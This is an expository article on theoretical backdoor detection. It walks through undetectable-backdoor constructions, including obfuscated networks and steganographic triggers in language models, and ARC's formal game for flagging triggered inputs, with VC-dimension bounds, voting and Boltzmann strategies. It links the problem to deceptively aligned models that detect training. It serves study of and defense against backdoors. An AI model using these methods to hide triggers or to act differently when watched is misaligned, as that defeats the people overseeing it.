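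The white-box results cover networks with one hidden layer, where the trainer draws the first-layer weights at random and never updates them. In most networks in use, training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random weights could survive such training. In a later lecture of the same MIT course, Vafa and colleagues still describe white-box undetectable backdoors as known only for a limited class of models.

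An undetectable backdoor may also be less useful to its owner than it sounds. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key to the Random Fourier Features backdoor can feasibly find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Others could then offer the same service as Snoogle, and the bank would be no safer.

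In these theorems, the defender has to judge the model without ever receiving a triggered input. The theorems therefore don't establish whether the bank could recognise a cleaned file when one arrived.

It is not obvious how the bank would do so with the second construction, because every unit computes a cosine on a cleaned file just as it does on any other, and no check succeeds or fails. But the backdoor is easy to replicate. If a customer is refused a loan, has the file cleaned and applies again, the bank can subtract the first file from the second to obtain s. It can then confirm that ⟨g<sub>i</sub>, s⟩ is close to a whole number plus a half for every unit, and test later files by subtracting s and seeing whether the decision flips. Subtracting s also flips the decision on an honest file, so the bank would have to judge which of the two versions looks like a real application.

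### Later constructions

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the trainer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but is very hard to understand, and a company might use it to protect trade secrets or private training data. The kind used in the paper guarantees that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, their obfuscated versions are computationally indistinguishable.

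Their construction uses a branch like the one described earlier, which compares an output of a pseudorandom generator G with a stored string. If the string is random, the network almost certainly computes the same function as a network without the branch, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. If Snoogle replaces the random string with an output of G, the network has a backdoor, and no feasible procedure can detect the replacement. A signature check also makes the backdoor non-replicable, and obfuscation prevents the bank from watching that check succeed.

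For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues hide the trigger with steganography, which conceals a message inside ordinary-looking text. A prompt with the right hidden message makes the model behave like a second, malicious one. Kalavasis and colleagues describe all these constructions as purely theoretical. Honest trainers would have to obfuscate their models too, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider the obfuscation required far from practical.

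Other work studies networks closer to the ones people use. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the signature construction to image classifiers and also considers benign uses, such as a hidden mark that could prove who owns a model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* takes the idea of a secret direction with slightly too much variation and applies it to already trained image classifiers with many layers.

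Bogdanov and colleagues removed the limit on the defender's computing power, but for a different sort of backdoor. Their networks can have many layers, but the first must be a fixed random one that maps n numbers to a much smaller set of m numbers, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. Snoogle picks a secret key z, a row of +1s and −1s, and draws the first layer so that it maps z almost to zero. The key lets Snoogle alter every entry in a file, by adding z, while barely changing the classifier's output, but it doesn't turn a denial into an approval. Nobody without the key can feasibly find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

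Even a detector with unlimited computing power could distinguish these models from models without a backdoor with an advantage over guessing of only about √(m/n), where n inputs are compressed to m, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For a million inputs compressed to 100, that is around 1%. This advantage is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and a quick test can achieve it by adding up the squares of the first-layer weights, since the total is slightly lower in a backdoored model.

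Honestly trained models of this type almost always contain pairs of inputs that collide in the same way, but no one can feasibly find them. Snoogle can find such a pair in its own model because it has information that is not in the weights.

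## The game of flagging a triggered input

The theorems on undetectable backdoors concern a bank that has a classifier but no suspicious file. Christiano and colleagues ask whether a bank that also has a file can tell that something is wrong. They model this as a game between an attacker and a defender, with rules exact enough to prove theorems about who wins.

### The rules

The game uses a fixed class of functions F, such as all networks of a certain size. Each function in F takes a string of n bits and returns 0 or 1. In the loan example, the string is a customer's file and 1 means approval. If a neutral referee makes the random choices, one round goes like this:

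1. Snoogle chooses the distribution D of ordinary files and an original function f from F.
2. The referee draws a trigger x\* from D and shows it to Snoogle.
3. Snoogle chooses a backdoored function f\* from F.
4. The referee tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the referee draws a fresh file x from D and gives the bank the honest pair (f, x). If it lands tails, the referee gives the bank the backdoored pair (f\*, x\*).
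5. The bank accepts or rejects the pair. It wins if it accepts an honest pair or rejects a backdoored one.

To count as a backdoor, Snoogle's f\* must differ from f on x\*, and it must differ from f on an ordinary file with probability at most ε. Christiano and colleagues call such a function ε-valid. If f\* is not ε-valid and the coin lands tails, the bank wins regardless of its answer.

The bank receives the full description of whichever function is in the pair, along with the file, the function's answer to it, and the value of ε. It can also draw ordinary files from D and see that function's answers to them. It never receives f and f\* together.

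The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the bank has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every possible Snoogle. In symbols, the strategy must satisfy

E<sub>x\*∼D</sub> [ min<sub>f\*</sub> Pr(the bank wins) ] ≥ 1 − δ for every D and every f in F.

The minimum over f\* is inside the average over x\*, so Snoogle can tailor the backdoored function f\* to the trigger x\*. Snoogle has to choose D and f without knowing the trigger, because they are outside the average.

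Snoogle is a powerful attacker. It knows the bank's strategy in advance, except for the outcomes of any coin tosses the strategy uses, and the definition doesn't limit its computing power. It can also choose f\* directly, which, as Kaneko notes, an attacker who only poisons training data can't do. ARC lets the attacker choose f and D as worst-case assumptions, since a defender may know little about the original function.

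The definition also extends to models that output numbers, such as a credit limit in some suitable unit. The two conditions then become

- E<sub>x∼D</sub> [ (f\*(x) − f(x))<sup>2</sup> ] ≤ ε
- | f\*(x\*) − f(x\*) | ≥ 1

If the only outputs are 0 and 1, the squared difference is 1 wherever the functions disagree and 0 elsewhere, so these are the same conditions as before.

### What a given confidence is worth

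A bank that tosses a coin wins at least half its rounds, so only a confidence above ½ means anything. Suppose the bank wrongly rejects honest pairs with probability a and wrongly accepts backdoored pairs with probability b. Against valid backdoors, it wins with probability

1 − (a + b)/2

With a = 1% and b = 5%, the confidence is 97%. Conversely, a strategy with confidence 1 − δ wrongly rejects at most 2δ of honest pairs.

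The referee's coin makes triggers far more common than they would be at a real bank. A strategy with 99% confidence could still reject 2% of honest files, which is a lot for a bank that checks every applicant. The bank would therefore want a class for which δ can be made very small.

The game also never pairs the backdoored function with an ordinary file, although a bank using Snoogle's classifier would see that pairing nearly all the time. The bank still cannot win by rejecting every file once it suspects the classifier, which would make its detector useless in practice. Because f\* belongs to F, Snoogle could have chosen it as the original function. A strategy with confidence 1 − δ must therefore accept all but a fraction 2δ of ordinary files when the function is f\*, just as it must for f.

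### Why Snoogle must choose f before it sees the trigger

Snoogle cannot choose its own trigger because the conditions on f and f\* are symmetric. If Snoogle could choose everything, it could take two functions that agree on nearly every file, pick a file on which they disagree as the trigger, and call either function the original. ARC concludes that, in that case, a defender could not in general do better than chance.

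Having the referee draw the trigger is not enough to fix this. Christiano and colleagues show why with a class of functions that each output 1 on exactly one input. In the bank example, each classifier approves one file and denies all the others. Suppose files are 10 bits long, so there are 1,024 possible files, all equally likely.

If the rules instead let Snoogle see x\* before it chooses f, it can let f be the classifier that approves x\* and f\* be a classifier that approves some other file, chosen at random. These disagree on two files out of 1,024, so f\* is valid if ε is at least about 0.2%. Here the tampering removes an approval. When the coin lands tails, the bank receives a classifier that approves some random file, together with an unrelated file that it denies. When the coin lands heads, the bank almost always receives the same sort of pair.

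The only difference is that an honest applicant's file has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the approved one. Snoogle can reproduce this chance too, by drawing the file that f\* approves from all 1,024 and, if the draw is x\*, choosing an f that approves a different file. Honest and backdoored pairs then have exactly the same distribution, so no strategy can win more than half the time, even with unlimited computing power.

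Under the actual rules, Snoogle has to choose f before the referee draws the trigger x\*. Suppose f approves only the file y. With probability 1,023/1,024, x\* differs from y, so f denies it. A valid f\* then has to approve x\*, and only one function in the class does. Snoogle has to use that function, and the bank can notice the approval at the trigger.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) had already used a random target in a related problem, in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*. Their attacker learns which input a model will face, then replaces a limited fraction of the training examples to make the model get it wrong. One of their examples is a loan applicant who tampers with the bank's training data to get a loan. The learner does not know the target. They define its error as the probability that some permitted tampering would make it fail on a randomly drawn target.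 They reason that even without an attacker, no learner with finite data can be right about every input, so one can only ask it to be right about most. The distribution of labelled examples determines the correct answers in their problem, whereas only the order of play determines which function is the original in the backdoor game.

Hanneke and colleagues' loan applicant can also illustrate the random trigger. A customer brings Snoogle an unaltered file, and Snoogle has to build a classifier that changes the decision for that customer. In the profile-cleaning service, Snoogle instead builds the classifier first and later alters files to suit it. A file with a valid signature would almost never turn up by chance, but the trigger in this game is a typical draw from D, so the bank can't win just by noticing that a file looks strange.

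The random trigger is a simplification. In deceptive alignment, f\* differs from f in how the model reasons, including how it works out whether it is in training, and ARC says this difference is hard to formalise. ARC suggests other ways to break the symmetry: requiring f to be learned from a dataset, letting the attacker choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, limiting the attacker's computing power, or letting the defender see a record of the attacker's computation.

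Some such restriction is needed. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who chooses the distribution of triggers. The attacker replaces some of the training examples with draws from this distribution and later submits another draw from it. The detector is given the whole training set, the submitted input and the exact distribution of clean examples. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the clean and backdoored cases are equally likely, no detector is guaranteed to do better than guessing against every such attacker.

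In the proof, the attacker picks a large random set of possible inputs and draws its triggers from that set. A detector without access to the set can't distinguish these draws from ordinary ones until some of them repeat. Repeats become likely only when the number of draws is around the square root of the set's size. For images of handwritten digits, a detector with an error rate of at most 10% would need more than 10<sup>942</sup> training examples.

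This result does not carry over directly to the game, because Pichler and colleagues define a backdoor by the distribution of the training data and don't require the resulting model to get anything wrong. But it shows that seeing the input may not help if the attacker has enough control over the triggers.

### What the file adds

In any one round, the bank can match an inspector who sees only the function by running the inspector's test and ignoring the file. The best runtime strategy therefore wins at least as often as the best whole-model strategy. Pichler and colleagues use the same reasoning to rank detectors by how much information they receive, since a detector can always discard extra information. The argument compares success rates within a round, so it leaves out the computing resources needed to run a detector on every file that arrives.

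The file can make a large difference. In the earlier example, each classifier approves one of 1,024 files. Suppose that Snoogle picks y at random, so that f is equally likely to be any function in the class. This is a fair test of a whole-model strategy, because one that wins against every f also wins on average. After the referee draws x\*, Snoogle chooses the f\* that approves x\*.

An inspector who sees only the classifier learns which file it approves. If the coin landed heads, that file is y, which Snoogle picked at random. If it landed tails, the file is x\*, which the referee picked at random. Either way, all 1,024 classifiers are equally likely, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power can only guess how the coin landed.

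Now give the bank the file too, and let it reject the pair whenever the classifier approves the file.

| Coin | What the bank receives | Chance that the classifier approves the file |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | f and a fresh random file | 1/1,024 |
| Tails | f\* and x\* | 1 |

The bank errs only if the coin lands heads and the fresh file happens to be y. It wins with probability

½ × (1 − 1/1,024) + ½ × 1 = 1 − 1/2,048 ≈ 99.95%

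There is also a 1 in 1,024 chance that x\* and y are the same file. Snoogle's f\* is then identical to f, so it is not valid and the bank wins if the coin lands tails. A cleverer Snoogle would remove the approval of x\* in this case, which would reduce the bank's chance of winning to 1 − 1/1,024, or about 99.90%. With 100-bit files, the bank would lose only about one round in 10<sup>30</sup>.

The file alone would not help the bank, because x and x\* are both random draws from D. The bank wins by noticing that this particular classifier approves this file.

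A standard formula that Pichler and colleagues use shows that no cleverer rule would do better against the simple attack. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. If a detector has to say which of two equally likely distributions produced what it sees, its best possible chance of being right is

½ + ½ × (total variation distance)

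For the classifier alone, the distance is 0 and the formula gives ½. For the classifier and file together, the event whose probability differs most is the classifier approving the file. This has probability 1 for backdoored pairs and 1/1,024 for honest ones, so the distance is 1,023/1,024 and the formula gives 1 − 1/2,048.

Bogdanov and colleagues bound the same distance, and so an inspector's advantage, at around 1% for their deep networks. Even with unlimited computing power, the inspector would be right only about 50.5% of the time. But their backdoor doesn't reverse decisions, so it doesn't fit this game, and their result leaves open whether a runtime detector would do better.

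### A backdoor exists only relative to f

The inspector in the example knows which file the classifier approves, but every classifier in the class approves exactly one file, and the inspector has no reason to suspect one file more than another. Once an applicant submits a file, the bank can check whether it is the one the classifier approves. If it is, either an honest applicant was very lucky or Snoogle made the classifier approve that file.

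Whether a classifier is backdoored depends on the round of the game, not on the classifier alone. The function that approves only file number 500 is the original in a round where Snoogle chooses it as f, but it is the backdoored function in a round where f approves some other file and the trigger is number 500.

For this reason, whole-model detection also fails in the game for many other classes. For any test an inspector might use, Snoogle can choose f to be the function in F that the test is most likely to reject. The test then rejects f\* no more often than it rejects f, so the inspector wins at most half the time, provided that Snoogle can find a valid f\* for every trigger.

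This argument needs no cryptography, because any function in the class may be the original. In Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems, the inspector knows what honest training produces, and the proofs that it fails assume that certain problems are computationally hard. The game therefore shows how much a file can add when the bank lacks that knowledge, but it reveals little about how hard it would be to inspect a network if the bank had it.

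A customer whose file really is y deserves approval, but the bank's rule in the example will always reject the pair, because the bank can't tell an honest exception from a planted one. This hardly matters if y is no more common than any other file.

But Snoogle also chooses D, and it could make y the file that nearly every customer submits, so that the bank would reject nearly every honest pair. The bank can avoid this by drawing some ordinary files and rejecting an approved file only if approvals are rare among them. Every other function in the class denies y, so if y appears with probability greater than ε, no valid f\* exists and the bank can safely accept everything.

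Having the file helps the bank less in some classes than in others. If F contained every possible function on 10-bit files, Snoogle could pick f at random and reverse its answer on x\*. The result would look like any other random function, so the bank would again have to guess, even with the file. How well the bank can do depends on how varied the class is, as measured by its VC dimension.

### The bank's extra move

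Christiano and colleagues are content with a runtime detector because it in effect lets the bank modify the model after Snoogle has modified it. Suppose there are only two possible answers. If a file is a trigger, f\* gives the wrong answer and f would have given the other one. A bank with a perfect runtime detector could therefore run f\*, reverse its answer on every file that the detector flagged, and recover f exactly.

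The extra move helps the bank even though Snoogle already knows the bank's strategy when it chooses f\*. The bank gains because it applies that strategy to the function Snoogle actually built and the file that actually arrived.

With an imperfect detector, the bank recovers f only approximately. In the example, reversing every approval produces a classifier that denies all 1,024 files. This classifier is wrong only about y, and it is the same whether Snoogle delivered f or f\*.

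## Why runtime detection is possible in principle

The bank can win almost every round when each classifier in the class approves exactly one file, but it can only guess when the class contains every function on 10-bit files. Christiano and colleagues prove that how well a bank with unlimited computing time can do depends on the disagreement rate ε and the VC dimension of the class. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced the VC dimension in 1971 to measure how varied a class of functions is.

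### VC dimension

Suppose every classifier in a class approves loans up to some limit and denies larger ones, and the classifiers differ only in the limit. Some approve an application for $10,000 and others deny it. If we add a second application for $20,000, a classifier can approve both, deny both, or approve only the smaller loan, but none can approve the larger loan and deny the smaller.

A class shatters a set of files if its classifiers can produce every possible combination of approvals and denials for those files. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. The class with a single limit has VC dimension 1. If each classifier has a lower and an upper limit and approves the amounts in between, the VC dimension is 2. These classifiers can produce all four combinations for two files, but with three files they can't approve the smallest and largest loans while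 denying the middle one.

The class whose members each approve one file also has VC dimension 1, because no member approves two files. The class of all functions on 10-bit files shatters the whole set of 1,024 files, so its VC dimension is 1,024.

Shattering d files takes at least 2<sup>d</sup> different functions. A network with N weights, each a 32-bit number, can represent at most 2<sup>32N</sup> functions, so its VC dimension is at most 32N. ARC treats a neural network's VC dimension as similar to its number of weights.

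If a class of functions shatters a set of files, every combination of answers is possible, so knowing all but one of the answers doesn't help predict the last. On sets larger than the class's VC dimension d, some combinations are impossible. When m is much larger than d, the functions can produce at most roughly (m/d)<sup>d</sup> combinations of answers on m files, far fewer than 2<sup>m</sup>. The bank can use these constraints to predict what the original function would have answered.

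### How confident the bank can be

Write d for the VC dimension of the class F. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence the bank can achieve is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(dε) )

Here Θ(dε) means a quantity between two fixed multiples of dε, which the proof gives. The bank has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε against every attacker. Whatever strategy the bank uses, Snoogle can limit the bank's probability of winning to the larger of 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 and ½. The bank can therefore be almost sure of winning if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d.

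### Relearning the classifier

If the bank knew what f would answer on the submitted file, it could compare that with the answer from the classifier it received. The two answers would match on an honest pair, because the bank has f itself, and differ on a backdoored pair, because f\* must disagree with f on the trigger.

The bank doesn't have f, but it can ask the delivered classifier about ordinary files, where f and f\* nearly always agree. The strategy goes as follows:

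1. Draw a limited number of ordinary files from D and record the delivered classifier's answers.
2. Use only these examples to predict the answer on the submitted file.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh files.
4. Reject the pair if more than half of the predictions contradict the delivered classifier's answer on the submitted file.

ARC calls this method "distillation plus ensembling", and the bank can use it without reading the weights. Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers, and ensembling means combining several models, here by majority vote.

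Christiano and colleagues make the predictions with a method from Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's *Predicting {0,1}-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points* (1994). Given m − 1 labelled examples, it predicts the label of one more random input with an error rate of at most d/m.

The class with a single loan limit shows where this bound comes from. Suppose the bank has seen m − 1 files and a new one arrives. If the new amount is below an amount the classifier has approved, the classifier must approve it too, and if it is above an amount the classifier has denied, the classifier must deny it. Otherwise the new amount falls in the gap between the approved and denied loans, and the bank has to guess. If it always predicts a denial there, it is wrong only when the new file is the largest approved loan among all m. Each of the m files is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of an error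 is at most 1/m.

For a general class, the method lists every way the class can label all m files and joins two labellings with a line if they differ on exactly one file. If the known labels don't determine the new one, exactly two labellings fit them, and a line joins the two. The method predicts the label given by the labelling it chose in advance for that line. It makes these choices so that each labelling is rejected on at most d of its lines. The prediction is then wrong for at most d of the m files that could have been the new one, whatever the true labelling is. Rubinstein (2006) explains that the key step is to show that there are never more than d lines per labelling on average. The exact strategy takes exponential time because it has to search for suitable choices.

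*The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) proves that no method can guarantee a noticeably better error rate in terms of d and m. Christiano and colleagues predict one label at a time because standard results about learning a whole function would give a bound worse by a logarithmic factor.

### Choosing the sample size

If the bank has f\*, each file in its sample on which f and f\* disagree has the wrong label. A sample of m − 1 files contains at least one such file with probability at most (m − 1)ε. A smaller sample lowers this bound but raises another, because even with correct labels the prediction can be wrong with probability up to d/m.

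If d = 1,000 and ε = 10<sup>-6</sup>, a sample of 2,000 files has at most a 0.2% chance of containing a wrong label, but the bound on the prediction error is about 50%. With ten million files, the prediction error is at most 0.01% if all the labels are correct, but they almost never would be if f and f\* disagreed as often as the rules allow.

Christiano and colleagues set m just above 1/(5ε), so each vote uses 200,000 files here. A sample then contains a wrong label at most 20% of the time, and when all the labels are correct, the error rate is at most 1,000/200,001, or about 0.5%.

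### What the votes achieve

Suppose first that the pair is honest. All the labels come from f, so on average at most 0.5% of the votes are wrong. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity is at least k times its average with probability at most 1/k. A false alarm requires a majority of the votes to be wrong, which is at least 100 times the average share, so its probability is at most 1%.

If the pair is backdoored, the bank misses the trigger only if at least half the votes are wrong. In that case, either at least a quarter of the votes used a sample with a wrong label, or at least a quarter would have been wrong even with correct labels. Each vote uses a fresh sample, so the share of samples with a wrong label settles at 20% or less. The chance that it reaches 25% in r votes is at most exp(−r/200), which is about 0.7% for 1,000 votes and 0.005% for 2,000. By Markov's inequality again,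 the chance that at least a quarter of the votes would have been wrong with correct labels is at most 2%.

With enough votes, the bank therefore flags at most 1% of normal inputs and misses about 2% of triggered ones. The referee chooses between the two cases by a fair coin flip, so the bank wins at least about 98.5% of rounds.

The bank could use only one vote, but it would then need a smaller sample to avoid wrong labels. The best compromise, about 45,000 files, guarantees only about 95.5%. The gap between one vote and many widens as ε falls, because the failure bound shrinks with √(dε) for one vote and with dε for many.

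More votes cannot remove the remaining 2%, because every vote concerns the same file. If that file is so unusual that most samples lead to the wrong prediction, most votes will be wrong. Voting does protect the bank from an unlucky sample, which matters because the bound d/m is only an average over samples. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) prove in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* that some versions of the method achieve the best possible average but protect against bad samples no better than Markov's inequality implies.

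The argument also depends on the trigger being random. Snoogle chooses f\* after seeing x\*, but that choice can affect the votes only by putting wrong labels in the samples. Whether a vote would be right with correct labels depends on f and x\*, and the referee draws x\* after Snoogle has fixed f. If Snoogle could pick the trigger, it would pick one of the few files that relearning gets wrong even with correct labels.

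Any classifier in the class, backdoored or not, classifies some inputs differently than its relearned copies would. Such inputs make up at most about 1% of ordinary files, since otherwise the bank would raise more false alarms than the proof allows. If the classifier is backdoored, its trigger is nearly always one of these inputs. Christiano and colleagues describe this by calling the backdoored classifier "strange" and the relearned one more "normal".

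In the class where each classifier approves one of 1,024 files, nearly all examples in a sample are denials, so a sensible learner predicts denial. The bank therefore rejects every approval. That rule won about 99.90% of rounds, but the general theorem guarantees only about 97.1% with d = 1 and ε = 2/1,024.

### The source of the voting method

Christiano and colleagues took the voting method from Hanneke and colleagues, whose attacker tampers with training data. Their learner receives a single set of n examples, of which the attacker has replaced up to a fraction η. It divides the set into about 7ηn parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Since the attacker can change only ηn examples, it can corrupt at most about one part in seven. The learner's error is at most 42dη, and no learner can guarantee an error below some smaller constant times dη, at least while dη is small.

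The bank is in a stronger position than this learner because it can label as many fresh files as it likes, and Snoogle can't choose which files go into each sample.

### How the attacker can limit the bank

For the upper limit, Snoogle uses a set of d files that the class shatters. It gives every file except one, s, probability ε, and gives s the remaining probability. If ε is too large for this, Snoogle divides all the probability equally among the other d − 1 files. It then chooses an f that denies s and whose answers on the other files are decided by coin tosses.

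When the referee draws a trigger other than s, Snoogle reverses f's answer on that file and leaves the rest of the set unchanged. Because the class shatters the set, it contains a function that does this. That function is a valid f\*, since it disagrees with f only on a file that turns up with probability at most ε. As in the class of all functions on 10-bit files, reversing one random answer produces a function that can't be distinguished from an unaltered one. Relearning doesn't help, since the answers on the other files contain no information about the answer on the trigger.

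The bank can safely accept when the file is s, but it can only guess on any other file, so it wins with probability at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. The table below compares this limit with the guarantee from voting when d = 1,000.

| Disagreement rate ε | The bank can guarantee at least | Snoogle can hold it to |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-6</sup> | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 10<sup>-5</sup> | 85% | 99.5% |
| 10<sup>-4</sup> | 50% | 95% |
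| 10<sup>-3</sup> | 50% | 50.05% |

The bank can do little better than guess at random when ε = 10<sup>-3</sup>. At 10<sup>-4</sup>, the theorem settles almost nothing, because the constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of 30.

### Large neural networks

For a network with a billion weights, if we take d to be a billion, a 98.5% guarantee requires an ε of about 10<sup>-12</sup>. Each vote would then need about 200 billion examples.

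ARC argues that it is reasonable to assume ε is small enough in the case of deceptive alignment. If a deceptive model differed from a cooperative one much more often than once in d inputs, and developers trained on a number of examples proportional to the number of weights, training would repeatedly expose the difference and remove it. But this argument only brings ε down to around 1/d, depending on the amount of data per weight, and the proven guarantee exceeds 50% only when ε is below 1/(30d).

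The guarantee may also be too pessimistic. ARC notes that bounds based on VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks, and Kaneko calls them loose at the scale of current language models. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than the bounds require. A detector that learns could therefore use smaller samples, which would contain fewer wrong labels.

### Sampling a similar classifier

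Christiano and colleagues also describe a detector that doesn't relearn the classifier from examples. The bank picks a random member of F that resembles the delivered classifier, and rejects the pair if the two classifiers give different answers on the submitted file.

Write f′ for the delivered classifier and |h − f′| for the probability that h and f′ differ on an ordinary file. The bank starts with a prior P, which assigns a probability to each function in F before the bank has seen f′. It then draws a function h with probability proportional to

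P(h) × exp( −m|h − f′| )

Physicists call this form a Boltzmann distribution, so Christiano and colleagues call the detector the Boltzmann strategy. The number m controls how closely h must resemble f′, much as the sample size did, because exp(−m|h − f′|) is roughly the chance that h and f′ agree on m random files.

The bank again faces a trade-off, this time in the size of the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood should be small enough that most functions in it answer as f would, which Christiano and colleagues call "accurate", but large enough that centring it on f\* instead of f makes little difference, which they call "secure".

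The defense is secure because swapping f for f\* can change the probability of drawing any function h only by a limited factor. Since f and f\* differ on an ordinary file with probability at most ε, |h − f| and |h − f\*| differ by at most ε. The swap therefore changes the weight exp(−m|h − f′|) by a factor of at most exp(mε). The sum of the weights also changes by at most this factor, so the probability of drawing h, which is its weight divided by that sum, changes by a factor of at most exp(2mε). With m = 1/ε, this is e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. If a function drawn from around f would be wrong about the trigger 0.1% of the time, one drawn from around f\* is wrong at most 0.74% of the time, whichever f\* Snoogle chose.

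Accuracy depends on the prior. One that works is to draw m ordinary files, pick at random one of the labellings that F allows for them, and take any function in F that fits it. Because F allows only about (m/d)<sup>d</sup> labellings, this prior gives functions close to f a reasonable chance, whichever f Snoogle chose. With m = 1/ε, and provided that ε is at most 1/(2d), the bank's confidence is at least

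1 − O( dε log(1/(dε)) )

where O hides a constant factor. This is the same as for voting except for the logarithm, which is about 7 when dε is one in a thousand. Christiano and colleagues, who credit Dmitry Vaintrob with an earlier version of these results, show that their method of proof cannot do without it. A function drawn this way keeps some uncertainty about f, much as a learner would if a fixed share of its labels were wrong.

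A strategy closely related to the Boltzmann strategy solves a harder version of Hanneke and colleagues' problem. Their bound of 42dη assumes that some function in the class fits the untampered data perfectly, just as the backdoor game assumes that f belongs to F. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, drop this assumption and measure how much worse the learner does than the best function in the class. The best achievable excess error is then around √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. If dη is 0.001, that is about 3% instead of 0.1%, leaving constants aside. Their learner picks a function at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the function's error on the training data. The randomness is essential because in some cases an attacker can drive any deterministic learner's error close to 100%. The result doesn't carry over directly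 to backdoors, but it suggests that the bank's guarantee could weaken considerably if f lay outside the class the bank had assumed.

Despite the logarithm, Christiano and colleagues think the Boltzmann strategy is more promising than voting for catching real backdoors. It needs only one draw, whereas voting relearns the function repeatedly. The bank might also approximate the draw with less computation, for example by adding random noise to the delivered network's weights instead of training a new network. And it can draw functions from around f′ and measure how often they disagree with f′ on ordinary files, to estimate how accurate the neighbourhood is for the classifier it received.

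They also hope that approximations of the strategy could come closer to examining how the classifier reached its answer. Since a small change to f barely affects the distribution, the strategy doesn't treat f as especially trustworthy. It might therefore flag a backdoor that was already present in f, although this isn't a backdoor under the game's definition and they haven't proved that the strategy would detect it.

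## Where runtime detection becomes computationally infeasible

The voting strategy's guarantee applies only to a bank with unlimited computing power, because the strategy's learning method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also study what a detector can do in polynomial time, which depends on the class of functions.

### Efficient defendability

Let n be the length of a file in bits. A class F is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every positive ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ), the bank has a strategy that

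- wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker
- runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ

The condition on ε requires Snoogle to make f\* agree with f more closely as files get longer or as the bank asks for more confidence. Without it, hardly any class would qualify. For example, if the VC dimension d is 3 and ε is 1%, the upper limit of 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 is 99%, so no bank can win more than 99% of rounds, however long it computes.

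Once ε is polynomially small, the definition tests only whether the bank can win quickly. Christiano and colleagues assume that every function in F has a description of R bits, where R is polynomial in n, so d is at most R. A bank with unlimited computing time loses at most a fraction 15dε of rounds, so it reaches confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below δ/(15R).

### Classes the bank can learn quickly

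Leslie Valiant introduced the standard definition of feasible learning in 1984. A class of functions is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples of any function in the class to output, with high probability, a rule that is nearly always right. The algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs, and its running time may grow polynomially as the user demands more accuracy or certainty. The classifiers with a single loan limit are easy to learn, because the learner can set the limit at the largest approved loan in its sample.

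Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The bank uses the same voting strategy as before but replaces the slow learner with the fast one. To win 99% of rounds, it sets the learner's target error rate to at most 1/1,200 and accepts a 1/1,200 chance that the learner fails. Each vote then has at most a 1/600 chance of being wrong when its labels are correct. With 922 votes, the bank flags at most about 0.3% of honest files and misses at most about 1.7% of triggers.

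Most samples must still have no wrong labels, with at most a fifth containing a file on which f and f\* disagree. If the learner needs a million examples per sample, an ε of at most about one in five million guarantees this.

### Defending a class that nobody can learn

The converse is false in the random-oracle model, an idealised setting where every program can consult the same truly random function. Christiano and colleagues use a class of 2<sup>n</sup> functions, each reading its answers from a different part of the random function. Any two of them disagree on about half of all files, so Snoogle can't find a valid f\*, and the bank wins by accepting everything. No polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class, because a typical random function disagrees with every rule the algorithm could output on about half of all files.

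In this example the bank wins because there is never anything to detect. Christiano and colleagues therefore enlarge the class so that each function can override its answer on one file. Snoogle can now produce a valid f\* by placing the override at x\*. But the function's description shows which file has the override, so the bank can reject the pair if it received that file. The enlarged class is still infeasible to learn.

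"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" conjectures that, if one-way functions exist, some class of functions allows efficient trigger detection but not efficient learning, even without a random oracle. The proposed construction replaces the oracle with a pseudorandom function, which uses a short secret key to produce answers that look random to anyone without the key. The difficulty is that two keys might produce nearly identical functions, which would let an attacker swap one for the other. The paper also gives a more natural class, decision trees, for which detecting triggers is faster than learning when all inputs are equally likely.

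So the bank may be able to defend a class it cannot learn. It wins in the enlarged class because Snoogle's change is plainly visible in the description. Snoogle's obvious response is to make the description unreadable.

### Hiding a change to one answer

A Boolean circuit computes its output from input bits using simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. ARC says such circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist.

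An ideal obfuscator would rewrite a program so that its code reveals nothing a user couldn't learn by running it. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) explains in *Obfuscation*, researchers showed in 2001 that this is impossible, because a program's code always reveals something more. An indistinguishability obfuscator, the kind that Kalavasis and colleagues used, hides only the difference between circuits of the same size that agree on every input. That isn't enough for Snoogle, because f and f\* disagree on x\*.

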